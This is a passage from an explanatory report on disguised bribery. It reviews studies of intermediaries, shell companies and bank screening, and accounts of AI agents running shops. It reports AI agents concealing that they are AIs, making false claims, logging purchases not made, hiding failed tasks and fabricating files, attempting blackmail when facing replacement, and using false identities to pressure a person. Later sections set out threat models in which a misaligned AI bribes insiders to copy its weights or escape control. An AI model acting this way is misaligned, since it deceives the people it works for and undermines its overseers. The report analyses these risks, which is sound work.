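Direct payment is the better disguise in the first row but the worse one in the third. Working out which row applies would require a separate detection rate for each disguise, which none of these studies provides. Karpoff and colleagues estimated a single rate for all bribe-paying companies, regardless of how the companies paid.

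The way the OECD sorted its cases also makes it hard to tell how often companies hired officials as consultants. It counted a case as involving an intermediary if at least one bribe went through one. Teva bribed one official through a Russian distributor and paid another, in Ukraine, a monthly consulting fee, so a settlement covering both counts as an intermediary case and the figures don't show the direct fee. The 14% of cases without an intermediary could include bribes paid in cash as well as salaries or consulting fees. Payments like those to the American report writers would not appear, because the OECD counted only bribes to foreign officials for business advantages. About 57% of its cases concerned public contracts, and 4% concerned access to confidential information.

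The counts are a good reason for companies to check their agents, distributors and consultants, since most of the bribery that authorities have punished went through such people. But they are no reason to worry less about direct payments to insiders. A fair comparison would require knowing about every payment beforehand, including those that go undetected, which is possible in an experiment but not with conviction records.

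## Experiments on intermediaries, anonymous companies and payment screening

In an experiment, researchers can change one feature of a payment and keep the rest the same. Economists have used this method to test whether a middleman makes people more willing to bribe. Political scientists have written to thousands of firms to see which would set up a company or a bank account without asking who owned it. Researchers have also tested software for detecting corruption in official records, but those results are less relevant to disguised fees.

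### A bribery game with a middleman

Siemens and the Bonny Island partners had practical reasons to hire agents, who supplied contacts and invoices. In *Intermediaries in corruption*, Drugov, Hamman and Serra (2013) asked whether an agent also makes a bribe feel less wrong to the people who pay and receive it.

The three economists had people play a game for money at Florida State University. According to the instructions for *Intermediaries in Corruption*, a computer randomly put players into groups of four: a private citizen, a public official, an intermediary and an "other member of society". Players never learned who else was in their group, and they played only once. Each player began with 35 units, worth $8.75, on top of $10 for taking part.

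The citizen could pay the intermediary a fee of between 2 and 21 units. The intermediary kept one unit and had to offer the rest to the official as a bribe. The official, without seeing the offer, had to state for every possible bribe from 1 to 20 units whether they would accept it. If the official accepted a bribe of *b* units, the players ended with these amounts:

- citizen: 50 − *b*
- official: 30 + *b*
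- intermediary: 36
- other member of society: 20

If the official refused, the citizen lost only the one-unit commission, and the bystander lost nothing.

The official therefore gained from any bribe above 5 units and the citizen from any bribe below 15. A bribe of 10 left each of them with 40 units, five more than they started with, and cost the bystander 15. The group's total fell from 140 units to 136, whatever the size of the bribe.

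An official who cared only about money would have accepted 6 units. One who insisted on 12, or refused every bribe, was giving up money to avoid taking part. The economists could therefore use the smallest bribe an official would accept to measure what they call moral cost.

In two other versions, the citizen paid the official directly. The citizen had to guess what the official would accept in one version and was told in the other. The economists needed both because real agents often know an official's price, and that knowledge could increase bribery even if the agent had no effect on anyone's conscience. The officials did not know that citizens would see the amounts they said they would accept, so they had no reason to name a higher price as a bargaining tactic.

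Bribery increased when the intermediary was added to the game, and the economists concluded that both citizens and officials felt less moral reluctance. The intermediary had no contacts or skill and could not refuse to pass on the bribe, so the increase is hard to explain by anything useful it did.

The direction of the effect is more informative than its size, because a game with a few dollars at stake can't show how much an agent would sway an official who has been offered $20,000 and could go to prison for taking it. The game had no police or penalties, so it did not test the other main reason for using an agent, which is to make a bribe harder to trace. The players also read the word "bribe" throughout. A real consulting contract avoids the word, which might make bribery feel even less wrong, but the experiment did not test that.

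Students may also react differently from officials, such as one in her fifties with a pension to lose. Older players were more likely than younger ones to offer a bribe when citizens had to guess the official's price, but less likely to when there was an intermediary.

Some evidence suggests that bribery in the laboratory can resemble real bribery. Another group of economists had candidates offer exam graders a bribe for a better mark, first in a laboratory in a rich country and then in the field in a poorer one. Most of the effects were statistically indistinguishable between the two settings, and better-paid graders were less likely to accept the bribe in both. The experiment offers some reassurance about using students as subjects, though it did not involve middlemen.

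Drugov told the Spanish science news service Agencia SINC that anyone thinking of banning intermediaries from public services should first weigh what honest ones contribute. The result gives companies that already use agents a reason to have the employee who wants to hire one explain directly what the agent will do for the money.

### Asking for a company without an owner's name

When the intermediary is a company, someone has to register it, and corporate service providers do this for a fee. The rules of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body that sets standards against money laundering, require that each company be traceable to its beneficial owner.

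The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this rule in about 2010 and 2011 by writing to 3,773 providers in more than 170 countries and territories. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. The emails came from 21 fictitious men who all claimed to be consultants and asked what a company would cost and which identity documents they would need. The researchers chose consulting because it is a common reason to want a company and a common cover story for criminal money.

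The researchers counted a provider as at least partly complying if it asked for government photo identification, such as a copy of a passport. Of 7,146 approaches, 616 led to an offer to form a company without any identification. That was 22% of the approaches that got a reply.

*The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a summary of the same experiment by the research network EGAP, reports 7,456 emails. The difference is about 4%, too small to change the overall findings.

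Providers in offshore centres offered an untraceable company in fewer than 4% of approaches, compared with about 8% in developing countries and 10% in OECD countries. In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues analysed 1,639 firms in 176 countries and also found that those in OECD countries complied least. Providers in tax havens were even more careful when the email mentioned international law. Offshore providers probably complied more because rich countries spent years pressing offshore centres to tighten their rules and were less strict with firms at home.

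Nearly half of the providers were in the United States, and how badly they performed depends on which denominator is used to calculate the rates. The table compares them with providers elsewhere, using counts from Findley and Gullo's paper.

| Outcome | United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches | 2,996 | 4,150 |
| No reply | 78% | 49% |
| Refusal | 11% | 10% |
| Offer, identification required | 2% | 33% |
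| Offer, no identification required | 9% | 8% |

US providers offered untraceable companies in about the same share of all approaches as providers elsewhere. But most US firms never replied, probably because many serve only domestic customers. Among firms willing to do business, about four in five in the United States asked for no identification, compared with one in five elsewhere. The comparison among willing firms is better evidence about the rules, because a provider that never answers foreign emails has not shown how it treats customers.

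The researchers also varied the customer's apparent risk. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014) reports that hinting at terrorism or mentioning the US tax authority led to fewer offers of an anonymous company and fewer requests for proper documents. Both can fall together if more firms refuse or don't reply. Offering to pay a premium also reduced compliance. Providers were less likely to respond to customers who seemed to pose a corruption risk, the profile closest to a bribery scheme.

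These responses gave some protection, since a suspicious customer sometimes got nothing. But the rules expect providers to check risky customers more closely, and few did.

Findley and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. The share of approaches that led to an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share in which the provider asked for a certified identity document fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The second search for providers was more thorough, and some firms had closed since the first, so the change may reflect a different mix of firms. Still, if a decade of new ownership rules had transformed the industry, the figures should have moved clearly in the other direction.

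The same paper compares the first-round results with a database of each country's laws. Places with stricter laws in 2010 tended to have more compliant providers, but the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation in compliance. The researchers call this relationship relatively strong, which seems overstated.

### Asking banks for an account

A company without a bank account is of little use for paying anyone, so Findley, Nielson and Sharman also tested banks, this time using real companies. They registered 12 companies around the world and emailed roughly 5,000 banks three times each to ask for accounts. Everything they told the banks was true, but they did not disclose that the emails were part of a study.

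Some companies came from Australia or New Zealand, which served as the low-risk comparison. Others came from places that regulators' manuals link to tax evasion, corruption or terrorist financing. Some emails added that the owner would not reveal his identity. The researchers also varied the amount of business the company claimed to have done, from $500,000 to $30 million.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) found in *Banking bad?* that banks barely distinguished, if at all, between the high-risk and low-risk companies. The amount of money on offer made no clear difference either. Before the experiment, the researchers surveyed 116 scholars of international political economy, who expected banks to be highly sensitive to risk.

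*Behavioral Institutionalism*, an earlier draft by Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), reports that banks refused more often when the company was linked to Pakistan, which the study used to signal terrorism risk, or when the owner insisted on secrecy. But the banks still willing to open an account did not ask these customers for more proof. Banks replied less often to companies from countries with a reputation for corruption, but the banks that did reply treated these companies much like the others.

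About a third of the banks' replies that asked for identification did not specify that it had to be the owner's, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). The emails were written by a research assistant who was not the owner, so a bank that accepted her passport would have recorded her name instead of the owner's. Banks could make the same mistake with an AI-run company.

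The researchers considered three explanations. The first, that banks calculate profit and risk, did not fit the results, because banks neither preferred richer customers nor avoided riskier ones. The second, ordinary biases in human judgment, fitted some of the results but in places predicted larger effects. The researchers favour the third, that bank staff follow routines and handle every new company in much the same way. Bankers may also have disbelieved an unknown company's claim to have handled $30 million. That would explain why they ignored the money, but not why they ignored where the company was registered, which they could check.

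The low response rate is a more serious concern. Only 22.7% of the 15,563 approaches to banks got a reply, so careful banks might have protected themselves by ignoring the emails. To check for this, Findley and colleagues had first sent the banks a harmless enquiry. About 75% ignored it, so silence was mostly normal behaviour. When the researchers telephoned 95 of the silent banks, more than three quarters were unreachable on their published numbers.

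The experiment tested only how banks replied to emails. A bank that sends a friendly reply may still ask for more documents before it accepts any money, and it can review the customer's payments afterwards. But the results fit the OECD's count of concluded cases, very few of which began with a bank's report.

### Who has to name an owner now

At the time of the first experiment, no US law required most companies to tell the federal government who owned them. Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, most small companies had to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime office, from January 2024. Investigators and some banks would have had access to the list, but the public would not.

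In March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners. Foreign companies that register to do business in a US state still have to report, but they can leave out any owners who are US persons. Under that rule, an investigator looking into a consultancy formed in the United States has no up-to-date federal list of its owners.

That leaves banks as the main federal check, because they must still ask each new company customer who controls it and who owns at least 25% of it. Findley and his colleagues' results give little reason to rely on banks alone. But their experiment mostly tested how banks respond to emails from foreign companies, and a bank may know more about a local business.

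The European Union has kept its registers of beneficial owners but restricted who can see them. A 2018 directive opened them to everyone, but in November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that general public access violated privacy rights. Under a directive adopted in 2024, authorities keep full access, and journalists and campaigners can apply for access if they have a legitimate interest. The directive also gives the bodies that run the registers powers to check what companies report. A separate regulation, which applies from July 2027, defines a beneficial owner across the EU as anyone who holds 25% or more of a company or controls it in some other way.

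Checking the names in company registers matters because a company can enter a false one. Findley and colleagues found a Mr Jesus Christ, living in "Heaven", in the British register. Britain began requiring company directors and owners to verify their identities in November 2025. This will stop companies from listing invented people, but a real person standing in for someone else could still pass.

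Ownership registers would have helped more with some of the disguises in the court cases than with others. In the Statoil case, a reliable register could have connected the offshore company to the Iranian official. In the Russian case, the official's wife actually held the shares, so a register would have helped only if it recorded who ran the business. Registers don't help when the insider is paid in their own name, as the Ukrainian health official was.

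### Testing software that looks for corruption

Screening software can compare far more records than an auditor could read. It might look for a supplier that shares an address with an employee, or a consultant who is paid just after each contract award. Some programs follow fixed rules. Others learn from past cases, so their results depend heavily on which cases they learned from.

Brazil offers unusually good training data because the federal government has used a lottery to choose which municipalities to audit for corruption. Prosecutors tend to investigate where someone has already complained, but a lottery also reaches places that nobody suspects. In *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy*, Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025) trained a program to predict from a municipality's budget whether auditors would find corruption there. In their simulations, audits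 guided by the program found almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as the same number of random audits.

That gain is useful, but it only helps decide where to send auditors, because the program judged whole municipalities rather than individual payments. It also learned from the auditors' findings, so payments disguised well enough to regularly fool them would have counted as honest spending.

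Programs can also fail in a new setting. In *Transnational Machine Learning with Screens for Flagging Bid-Rigging Cartels*, Huber, Imhof and Ishii (2022) studied companies that secretly agree on their bids for public contracts. This offence differs from bribery but also leaves traces in procurement records. A program trained and tested on tenders from Okinawa in Japan classified 88% to 97% of them correctly. Accuracy fell substantially when the economists trained a program in Japan and tested it in Switzerland, or the reverse, partly because honest Japanese bids looked like rigged Swiss ones.

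A company that buys screening software could face the same problem. A program trained on one firm's invoices might flag another firm's normal practices as signs of bribery. The buyer should ask for results from companies and years that were not in the training data.

Published tests on sham consulting fees paid to insiders are hard to find, and an obvious reason is the lack of training data. The known cases mostly involve agents and offshore companies. A program that learned from them might treat a modest monthly fee to a named person as safe because it had seen few such fees. Programs that map ownership networks have a further weakness, since they cannot show links that no register records.

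A company's auditors could work around the shortage by adding invented suppliers and invoices to a copy of its accounts and measuring how many the software flags. They could calculate a separate detection rate for each disguise. But the test would cover only the disguises the auditors had thought of.

### What a flag is worth

Because bribes are rare, most of the workers that even good software flags will be honest, as in the earlier example of people with side income. To see how much a second check would help, suppose an employer has 100,000 workers, of whom 5,000 have outside consulting income, and 10 of those 5,000 are taking bribes. These numbers, and the error rates that follow, are invented.

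If 10 of 5,000 workers have been bribed, a screen that catches 80% of the bribed workers and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones would find 8 of the 10 but also flag about 250 honest workers. Only 8 of the 258 flags, or about 3%, would be right. A seller could still truthfully advertise the screen as 95% accurate. A program that flagged nobody would be 99.8% accurate, so accuracy is a poor way to compare products when bribes are this rare.

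If a manager treated a flag as proof, they would accuse 250 honest people for every 8 guilty ones. If each review took a day, one investigator would need about a year to review everyone flagged.

A second check can sharply reduce the number of honest workers flagged if it is independent, meaning that an honest worker who fails the first check is no more likely than any other honest worker to fail the second. Suppose the second check has the same error rates and the employer applies it only to the 258 flagged workers. It would flag 80% of the 8 bribed workers and 5% of the 250 honest ones, leaving about 6 bribed workers and 12 honest ones, so roughly a third of the remaining flags would be correct.

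Calculating with odds gives the same result. Before any checks, the odds that a worker with consulting income is taking bribes are 1 to 499. A bribed worker is 16 times as likely as an honest one to fail a check (80% divided by 5%), so each independent failure multiplies the odds by 16. The odds are about 1 to 31 after one failure and about 1 to 2 after two.

The benefit mostly disappears if the two checks make the same mistakes. For example, if both react to vague contracts, an honest consultant with a vague contract would tend to fail both. The last row of the table assumes that half of the honest workers flagged by the first check also fail the second.

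| Checks failed | Bribed workers | Honest workers | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 8 | about 250 | 3% |
| First and an independent second | about 6 | about 12 | 34% |
| First and a similar second | about 6 | about 125 | 5% |

Using two programs that read the same invoices is therefore likely to help less than combining one program with a different kind of evidence. If the first check uses the size and timing of payments, the second could test whether anyone received the advice, or whether the worker had made decisions that affected the payer. The employer's records may show those decisions, and an outside payer has less control over these records than over an invoice.

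A second check also makes the employer miss more bribed workers, about 4 of the 10 in the example instead of 2. The employer could partly make up for this by reviewing a small random sample of the people the software cleared, as Brazil did with its municipalities. With so few bribed workers, a sample of a few dozen people would probably include none, so the employer would need to run the reviews for years, or share results with other employers, to estimate how many the software misses.

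The example also assumes, optimistically, that the employer knows about all 5,000 consulting incomes. If 5 of the 10 bribed workers had hidden theirs, the first screen would catch only about 4 of the 10, and even perfect software would miss the 5 who hid their income.

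## AI agents observed running companies, hiring people and paying them

In April 2026 a small shop called Andon Market opened in San Francisco with an AI agent named Luna as its manager. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that can take actions such as sending emails and placing orders. Andon Labs, the start-up behind the experiment, gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Luna then hired two people to work there.

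The shop has several things a disguised bribe would need, including money, ordinary reasons to spend it, and people who know the manager only by phone and email. Nobody has reported that Luna bribed anyone, but the case is useful because reporters have described which steps the agent handled and which still needed a human.

### Who signed, who paid and who chose

NBC News visited the store for its opening. NBC News Clone's *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?*, an unofficial copy of the NBC report, describes the work that people still did. Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, who started Andon Labs in 2023, signed the lease. Their staff opened the bank and email accounts, gave Luna a list of first tasks and continued to approve significant purchases.

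| Step | What Luna did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Nothing, though it told NBC News that it had signed the lease | The founders signed for three years |
| Money | Spent with a card | Staff opened the bank account and approved significant purchases |
| Stock and services | Chose the goods, haggled with suppliers, ordered internet and security systems | An employee waited in the shop for deliveries and installers |
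| Recruitment | Wrote the advertisement, held the interviews and chose two people | The founders watched and, by their account, did not intervene |
| Employment | Set schedules and rules | Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the pay |
| Dismissal | Recommended it after prompting | Staff prompted, reviewed and carried it out |

Petersson told NBC News that Luna had "full financial autonomy" up to about $100,000, which is hard to reconcile with his team's approval of significant purchases. The report doesn't give the amount above which purchases needed approval. That amount matters for disguised payments because a reviewer who looks only at large orders might never see a monthly fee as small as the one Teva paid the Ukrainian health official.

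Andon Labs also uses a separate system that continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff if Luna breaks a rule, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Staff can then step in through a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs owns the shop through a wholly owned company called Vendings and Stuff, so a search for the beneficial owner would lead to people who can overrule Luna.

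The published finances suggest that Luna controlled the shop's daily spending but perhaps not its whole budget. In its first weeks, the shop spent about $15,000 on stock and took in $2,000 in sales, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026). Five months after the start, the balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186. Rent of about $7,500 a month would account for $37,500 of that $38,814 drop, leaving roughly $1,300 for stock and two full-time workers. Either sales improved a lot or Andon Labs paid some of the bills from another account.

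### Working for a manager nobody can see

Luna advertised on the job site Indeed and received more than 100 applications, by its own count. It interviewed about 20 people over video calls with its camera off. The calls lasted between five and 15 minutes, and Petersson said Luna sometimes offered the job after about three minutes. RetailWire reported that Luna made offers to about half of the applicants it interviewed, while Good Morning America reported a handful of offers.

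Luna did not volunteer that it was an AI. When a member of the lab's staff asked why, it replied that the information "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". It answered truthfully when one applicant remarked that they couldn't see its face. Felix Johnson, one of the two people it hired, knew what he was joining and told NBC News that the interview left him impressed and "a little jarred".

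For the shop's mural, Luna found local painters on the review site Yelp, wrote to several, and chose one who did not know at first that the client was an AI. The painter finished the job but told NBC News that the experience "felt a bit like a scam" until they confronted Luna about it.

The commission was an honest one for a mural of a smiling moon, and the shop had no sensitive information to ask for. But like the Americans who wrote reports for Dickson Yeo, the painter had agreed to work for a client without knowing who or what it was. People who work remotely often do this with new clients. If an AI system ran a research consultancy, a government employee who wrote for it might have even less reason than the painter to find out who or what the client was, since nobody would expect the client to visit.

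Luna also made false statements and practical mistakes. It told NBC News by phone that it had ordered tea from a particular supplier, then emailed a few minutes later to say that the shop didn't sell tea. It offered to visit an artist's studio in person. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, probably because it had trouble with a website menu, and it forgot to schedule staff for the shop's second day, Moneywise reported. Petersson said the voice system was much less reliable than the text one, but Luna made its false claim about the lease by email.

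A payer with these habits would struggle to maintain a cover story, because its messages would contradict each other. This is only weak reassurance, since writing a single false invoice takes much less consistency than running a shop, and Luna was then using Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Andon Labs had chosen partly because it was cheap.

### The first dismissal

In August, TIME reported that the shop's AI manager had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts (Perrigo, 2026, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*).

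Luna had written an employee handbook after the lab asked whether the shop had any basic rules. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a written warning, and further lateness to dismissal. But the handbook dropped out of Luna's working memory. When the employee wrote that they would arrive late, Luna told them not to rush, according to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*. One Sunday, the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late.

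The lab eventually told Luna to look for its own handbook. Luna found it and recommended a verbal warning, citing "no prior formal step on file". A staff member replied that there had already been several conversations about the lateness, and asked Luna to think about whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissal only after this, and staff reviewed and carried out the decision. Petersson conceded that the staff member had asked "a leading question", according to The Indian Express's *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026).

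Accounts differ on what Luna had done before that. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, wrote that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months. Mint wrote that Luna had excused each late arrival and warned nobody. Luna's remark about the empty file fits Mint's version better, though Luna could have forgotten its warnings, as it forgot its handbook.

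A human supplied the missing facts and hinted at the answer, so the episode is poor evidence that an AI agent will dismiss people on its own initiative. It better supports the idea that a manager can steer an agent to a decision and then describe the decision as the agent's. Someone at an AI-run company who wanted to bribe an official could likewise steer the agent into approving a consulting contract and then say the agent chose it.

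The memory problem would also make it much harder for an agent to sustain a long scheme than to pay one insider once. Siemens and the Bonny Island partners paid people for years and had to keep track of who was owed what. An agent that loses its own handbook would find that difficult unless it kept good files, and those files would be evidence.

It is not clear that newer models are less lenient. In another incident in July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee said they would be half an hour late and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna logged "no issue". Andon Labs said Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of the dismissal. It also replayed that case with seven leading models and said that most would have done the same. If the replay included the leading question, it mainly tested whether the models go along with a suggestion.

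### How far outsiders have checked

Reporters have checked parts of this story. NBC News visited the shop, interviewed its workers and dealt with Luna directly. TIME saw management logs and spoke to a remaining worker, according to Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*. The worker, whom TIME called Felix Carson, said of having an AI boss, "It's nauseating, but I'm here because I need work." NBC News had given the surname of a worker called Felix as Johnson, so even the well-reported parts of the story have small unresolved details.

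But the logs came from Andon Labs, which decides what to share, and no outside auditor appears to have reviewed the shop's accounts or its full record of decisions. The lab also benefits from the attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, called the shop a business with no clear purpose except to market the start-up behind it. That is a fair reason to doubt claims about how little the humans do, but less reason to doubt the failures, such as the lost handbook and the falling bank balance, since they do little to promote the lab's product.

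When commenters on Hacker News asked for logs that separated human decisions from AI ones, the AI agent Luna answered with a post, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*. In it, Luna claimed to make dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and to ask "the Board" when it got stuck. Luna had also told NBC News that it signed the lease, so its own account is weak evidence of who made the decisions.

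### Other companies and a market for tasks

Andon Labs runs a second business, a café in Stockholm, with an agent called Mona. In its first week of ordering, Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to the lab's own report, which Willison (2026) recounts in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame".

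Petersson has said that the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities and that the lab's businesses operate without human decision-makers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The inspection would be a useful outside check, but the account of it comes from him. The claim about decision-makers doesn't match what his staff do in San Francisco.

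The baristas' shelf suggests that human staff are one practical safeguard, because they notice when a business buys things it can't use. A company with no staff would lack that safeguard. Petersson said at Fortune's conference that such companies, with "basically" no humans in them, are the real threat to existing firms.

The journalist Evan Ratliff tried something similar with HurumoAI, a start-up he staffed with AI agents. The agents made up facts and mismanaged a human intern. Ratliff founded the company he is reporting on, so his account isn't independent either, and failures make good material for a journalist. But the made-up facts closely resemble Luna's tea order, so the problem probably isn't limited to one company's software.

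RentAHuman is a market where AI agents can hire people for tasks. Agents using it can skip most of what Luna had to do to find a worker, such as advertising the job and holding interviews. A listing there is weak evidence of what AI systems do on their own, because a person may have told the agent to post it or written it without an agent. Paying a stranger to run an errand is ordinary hiring, but the market and its other users could not easily tell from a short description whether a task required the worker to breach a duty to someone else.

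### Whose passport opened the account

People opened Andon Market's bank account, whereas ClawBank says its agent Manfred formed a company and obtained a bank account. ClawBank has an interest in people believing this, and nobody independent appears to have established whose identity documents the bank accepted.

If the bank was American and followed the ownership rules for new company customers, somebody had to give it a person's name. An agent could fill in every form but would still need a person's passport to finish the application. In that case, Manfred would have done the paperwork, and the bank's customer records would show an ordinary small company with a human in charge.

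The bank may also have accepted the wrong person's documents. Some of the banks that Findley, Nielson and Sharman emailed asked for identification without specifying whose, so knowing that the bank checked is not enough to answer the question about Manfred.

At Meow, which offers banking for AI agents, someone can pass the identity check honestly on the first day and then leave an agent to make the payments. To learn who decided to pay a particular consultant, the bank would need records of how the instruction was made, which ordinary ownership rules don't require.

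### Delaware's proposal for a company run by an agent

In July 2026, Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, chief executive of the firm Norm Ai, proposed a new legal form called the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage the company's daily affairs, and the company could own property, take on debts, and sue or be sued in its own name (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026, *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*).

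Each AIC would have a single member, a person or another organisation, who would have to keep it adequately funded. The member would be liable for the AIC's debts only if they failed to fund it or used it to commit fraud or deliberately break the law. The AIC would also have to keep a log of its activities.

These companies could operate only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial with special rules. A committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court would decide which ones to admit. An AIC would have to tell everyone it dealt with that it was a test entity, that the state did not endorse it, when the test would end and how to complain. Officials could suspend it or ask a court to dissolve it. Banking would be excluded, and the programme would end after 30 months.

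Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban would fail because software can already make contracts and pay suppliers, and the activity will move offshore or onto anonymous systems if the United States offers no accountable way to do it. In 2023, Nay argued that nothing in the law of several states clearly stops an AI agent from running a company without a human in charge. Both have a stake in the idea, since Norm Ai leads the partnership developing it and Patibanda-Sanchez would sit on the committee.

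The disclosure rule would help with the mural painter's problem. Someone who received a consulting offer from an AIC would know that an agent was managing the client and where to complain if a request seemed wrong. The log could help an investigator see when the agent drafted a contract and what it asked for in return, if the agent could not alter the entries.

The weakness is that the companies most worth watching have the least reason to apply. An ordinary limited liability company already protects its owner from most debts, and the owner doesn't have to explain the company to a committee or disclose that an agent is in charge. If Nay is right about existing law, someone could put an AI system in control of one today without filing anything unusual. Because the single member of an AIC may itself be an organisation, officials would still have to trace who is behind that organisation to find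 a human being.

In July the AIC was still a proposal, and its two backers were inviting companies to help develop the rules. The proposal is evidence that a state government takes AI-run companies seriously, but not that any such company has operated under the new form.

### What nobody seems to have measured

There appears to be no published controlled test of how often AI models offer, take or refuse bribes, though one may exist that has attracted little notice. The shops and cafés can't be used to estimate a rate either. Nobody put Luna, for example, in a situation where bribing an insider would have solved its problem.

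The closest example in these accounts is an informal trial at Fortune. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 of its editors and reporters tried to misuse Vendo, an agent that Andon Labs had set up to buy supplies for the event. Vendo refused to buy firearms or marijuana. Lichtenberg reports that one editor had another AI system forge a letter on hotel letterhead to make a request look official, and that Vendo rejected that too.

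Those refusals are mildly reassuring, but the journalists were openly trying to trick the agent, and their requests were obviously improper. A consulting contract with a data centre technician looks harmless unless the agent knows what the technician is supposed to do in return. In the case people worry about, the agent would know because it would have made the plan itself.

Vendo also recorded some items as bought when it hadn't bought them, then placed a rush of orders the night before the conference. The false entries were probably due to confusion, since it had too many requests at once, but an auditor relying on the records couldn't have known whether they were deliberate.

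Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of behaviour under controlled conditions in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*. They gave tasks with an obstacle, such as an unavailable information source, to agents built on 11 popular models and checked whether the agents admitted the failure. The agents typically hid it. Some guessed a result or switched to another source without telling the user, and some fabricated files. Instructions meant to prevent this reduced it only a little.

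An agent that fabricates a file to cover a failed task produces something close to the phony work product that Siemens's consultants left behind. But the agents in the study were hiding poor work from the people they worked for, and no money went to anyone. The study doesn't show that an agent would pay an insider, though it does give a reason to check an agent's records against something outside its control, such as a delivery or a bank statement.

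In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that an agent had used false identities to put improper pressure on a real person outside a test. This is closer to the worry about insiders than anything Luna did, though the agent used deception rather than payment.

Luna once gave something away in the hope of a favour. Andon Market's first customer, Petr Lebedev, asked for a discount because he might make a YouTube video about the shop, and Luna let him take a sweatshirt worth about $70. When an NBC News reporter asked for a similar deal on a candle, Luna refused. Shops give free goods to people who might publicise them, and Lebedev was a customer who had asked openly and had no duty to an employer to refuse the gift. If he had been a city inspector deciding whether the shop could stay open, the same sweatshirt could have been a bribe, and Luna would have needed to know his job to recognise that.

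## What carries over from human bribery to an AI payer

Nobody has publicly reported an AI system bribing an insider, so the worry depends on an argument from human cases. The argument has six premises:

1. Companies and intelligence services have passed off payments to insiders as fees for work, and some of those payments stayed hidden for years.
2. An AI system could control a business that has money and ordinary reasons to pay people.
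3. A misaligned AI system would sometimes do better by paying an insider than by any other means.
4. Some insiders would take the money and do what the payer asked.
5. The AI system could keep the arrangement secret for as long as it needed to.
6. One insider, or a few, could give it something important.

The court records establish the first premise but offer only indirect evidence for the other five. If each of those five had a 70% chance of being true, multiplying the chances would put the conclusion at about 17%. That is probably too low, because the premises tend to be true together. For example, a system that can run a profitable business is also more likely to be able to keep a secret.

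### Who thinks paid help is a serious route

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made an early version of the case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He asked what AI systems with roughly human abilities could do if they set out to overpower humanity, and left aside whether they would. They would need servers that nobody could switch off. He suggested they might use threats, deception, promises of better treatment later and help with making money to recruit people to rent servers and property for them. The recruits would be the official owners, so the authorities might not notice.

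Payment is only one item on that list. The Cold Takes post also assumes a huge number of AI systems, since the computing power used to train the first human-level one could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. With that many copies, a few bribed insiders might make little difference.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) considers a narrower case, an AI system working inside the company that built it. An employee could give the system more access, or copy its weights (the numbers that make up the model) to an outside server. The paper classes bribery as "inducement", one of several ways to manipulate staff, and suggests that a small fraction of ambitious employees might accept a bribe if the personal gain were very large. It gives no evidence for the size of that fraction.

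Much of the paper's evidence concerns methods other than bribery. For example, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of simulated scenarios in which it faced replacement. Blackmail requires a damaging secret but no money, so this result is weak evidence about bribery. Dassanayake and colleagues also judged that models in 2025 probably could not sustain a manipulation campaign in the real world. That judgment may be out of date, because the UK AI Security Institute found an agent using false identities to pressure a real person.

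The same paper cites work on "rogue replication" by Clymer and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. In that scenario, an AI system copies itself across the internet and gathers large resources. It would then have money and no employer watching it. But it would no longer need an insider to let it out, so any bribes would be for something else, such as physical work or an official's approval.

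Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that fairly simple agents can already commit physical crimes by hiring "taskers", people who do small jobs through online platforms. In one of his examples, an agent used a RentAHuman listing to ask for someone to hand a cold Pepsi to a man called David at the door of a Barcelona club. The listing suggests that an agent can easily ask strangers for help. But delivering a Pepsi breaches no duty to anyone, and Krook gives no example of an agent paying someone who breached one.

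### Why an AI system might not bother

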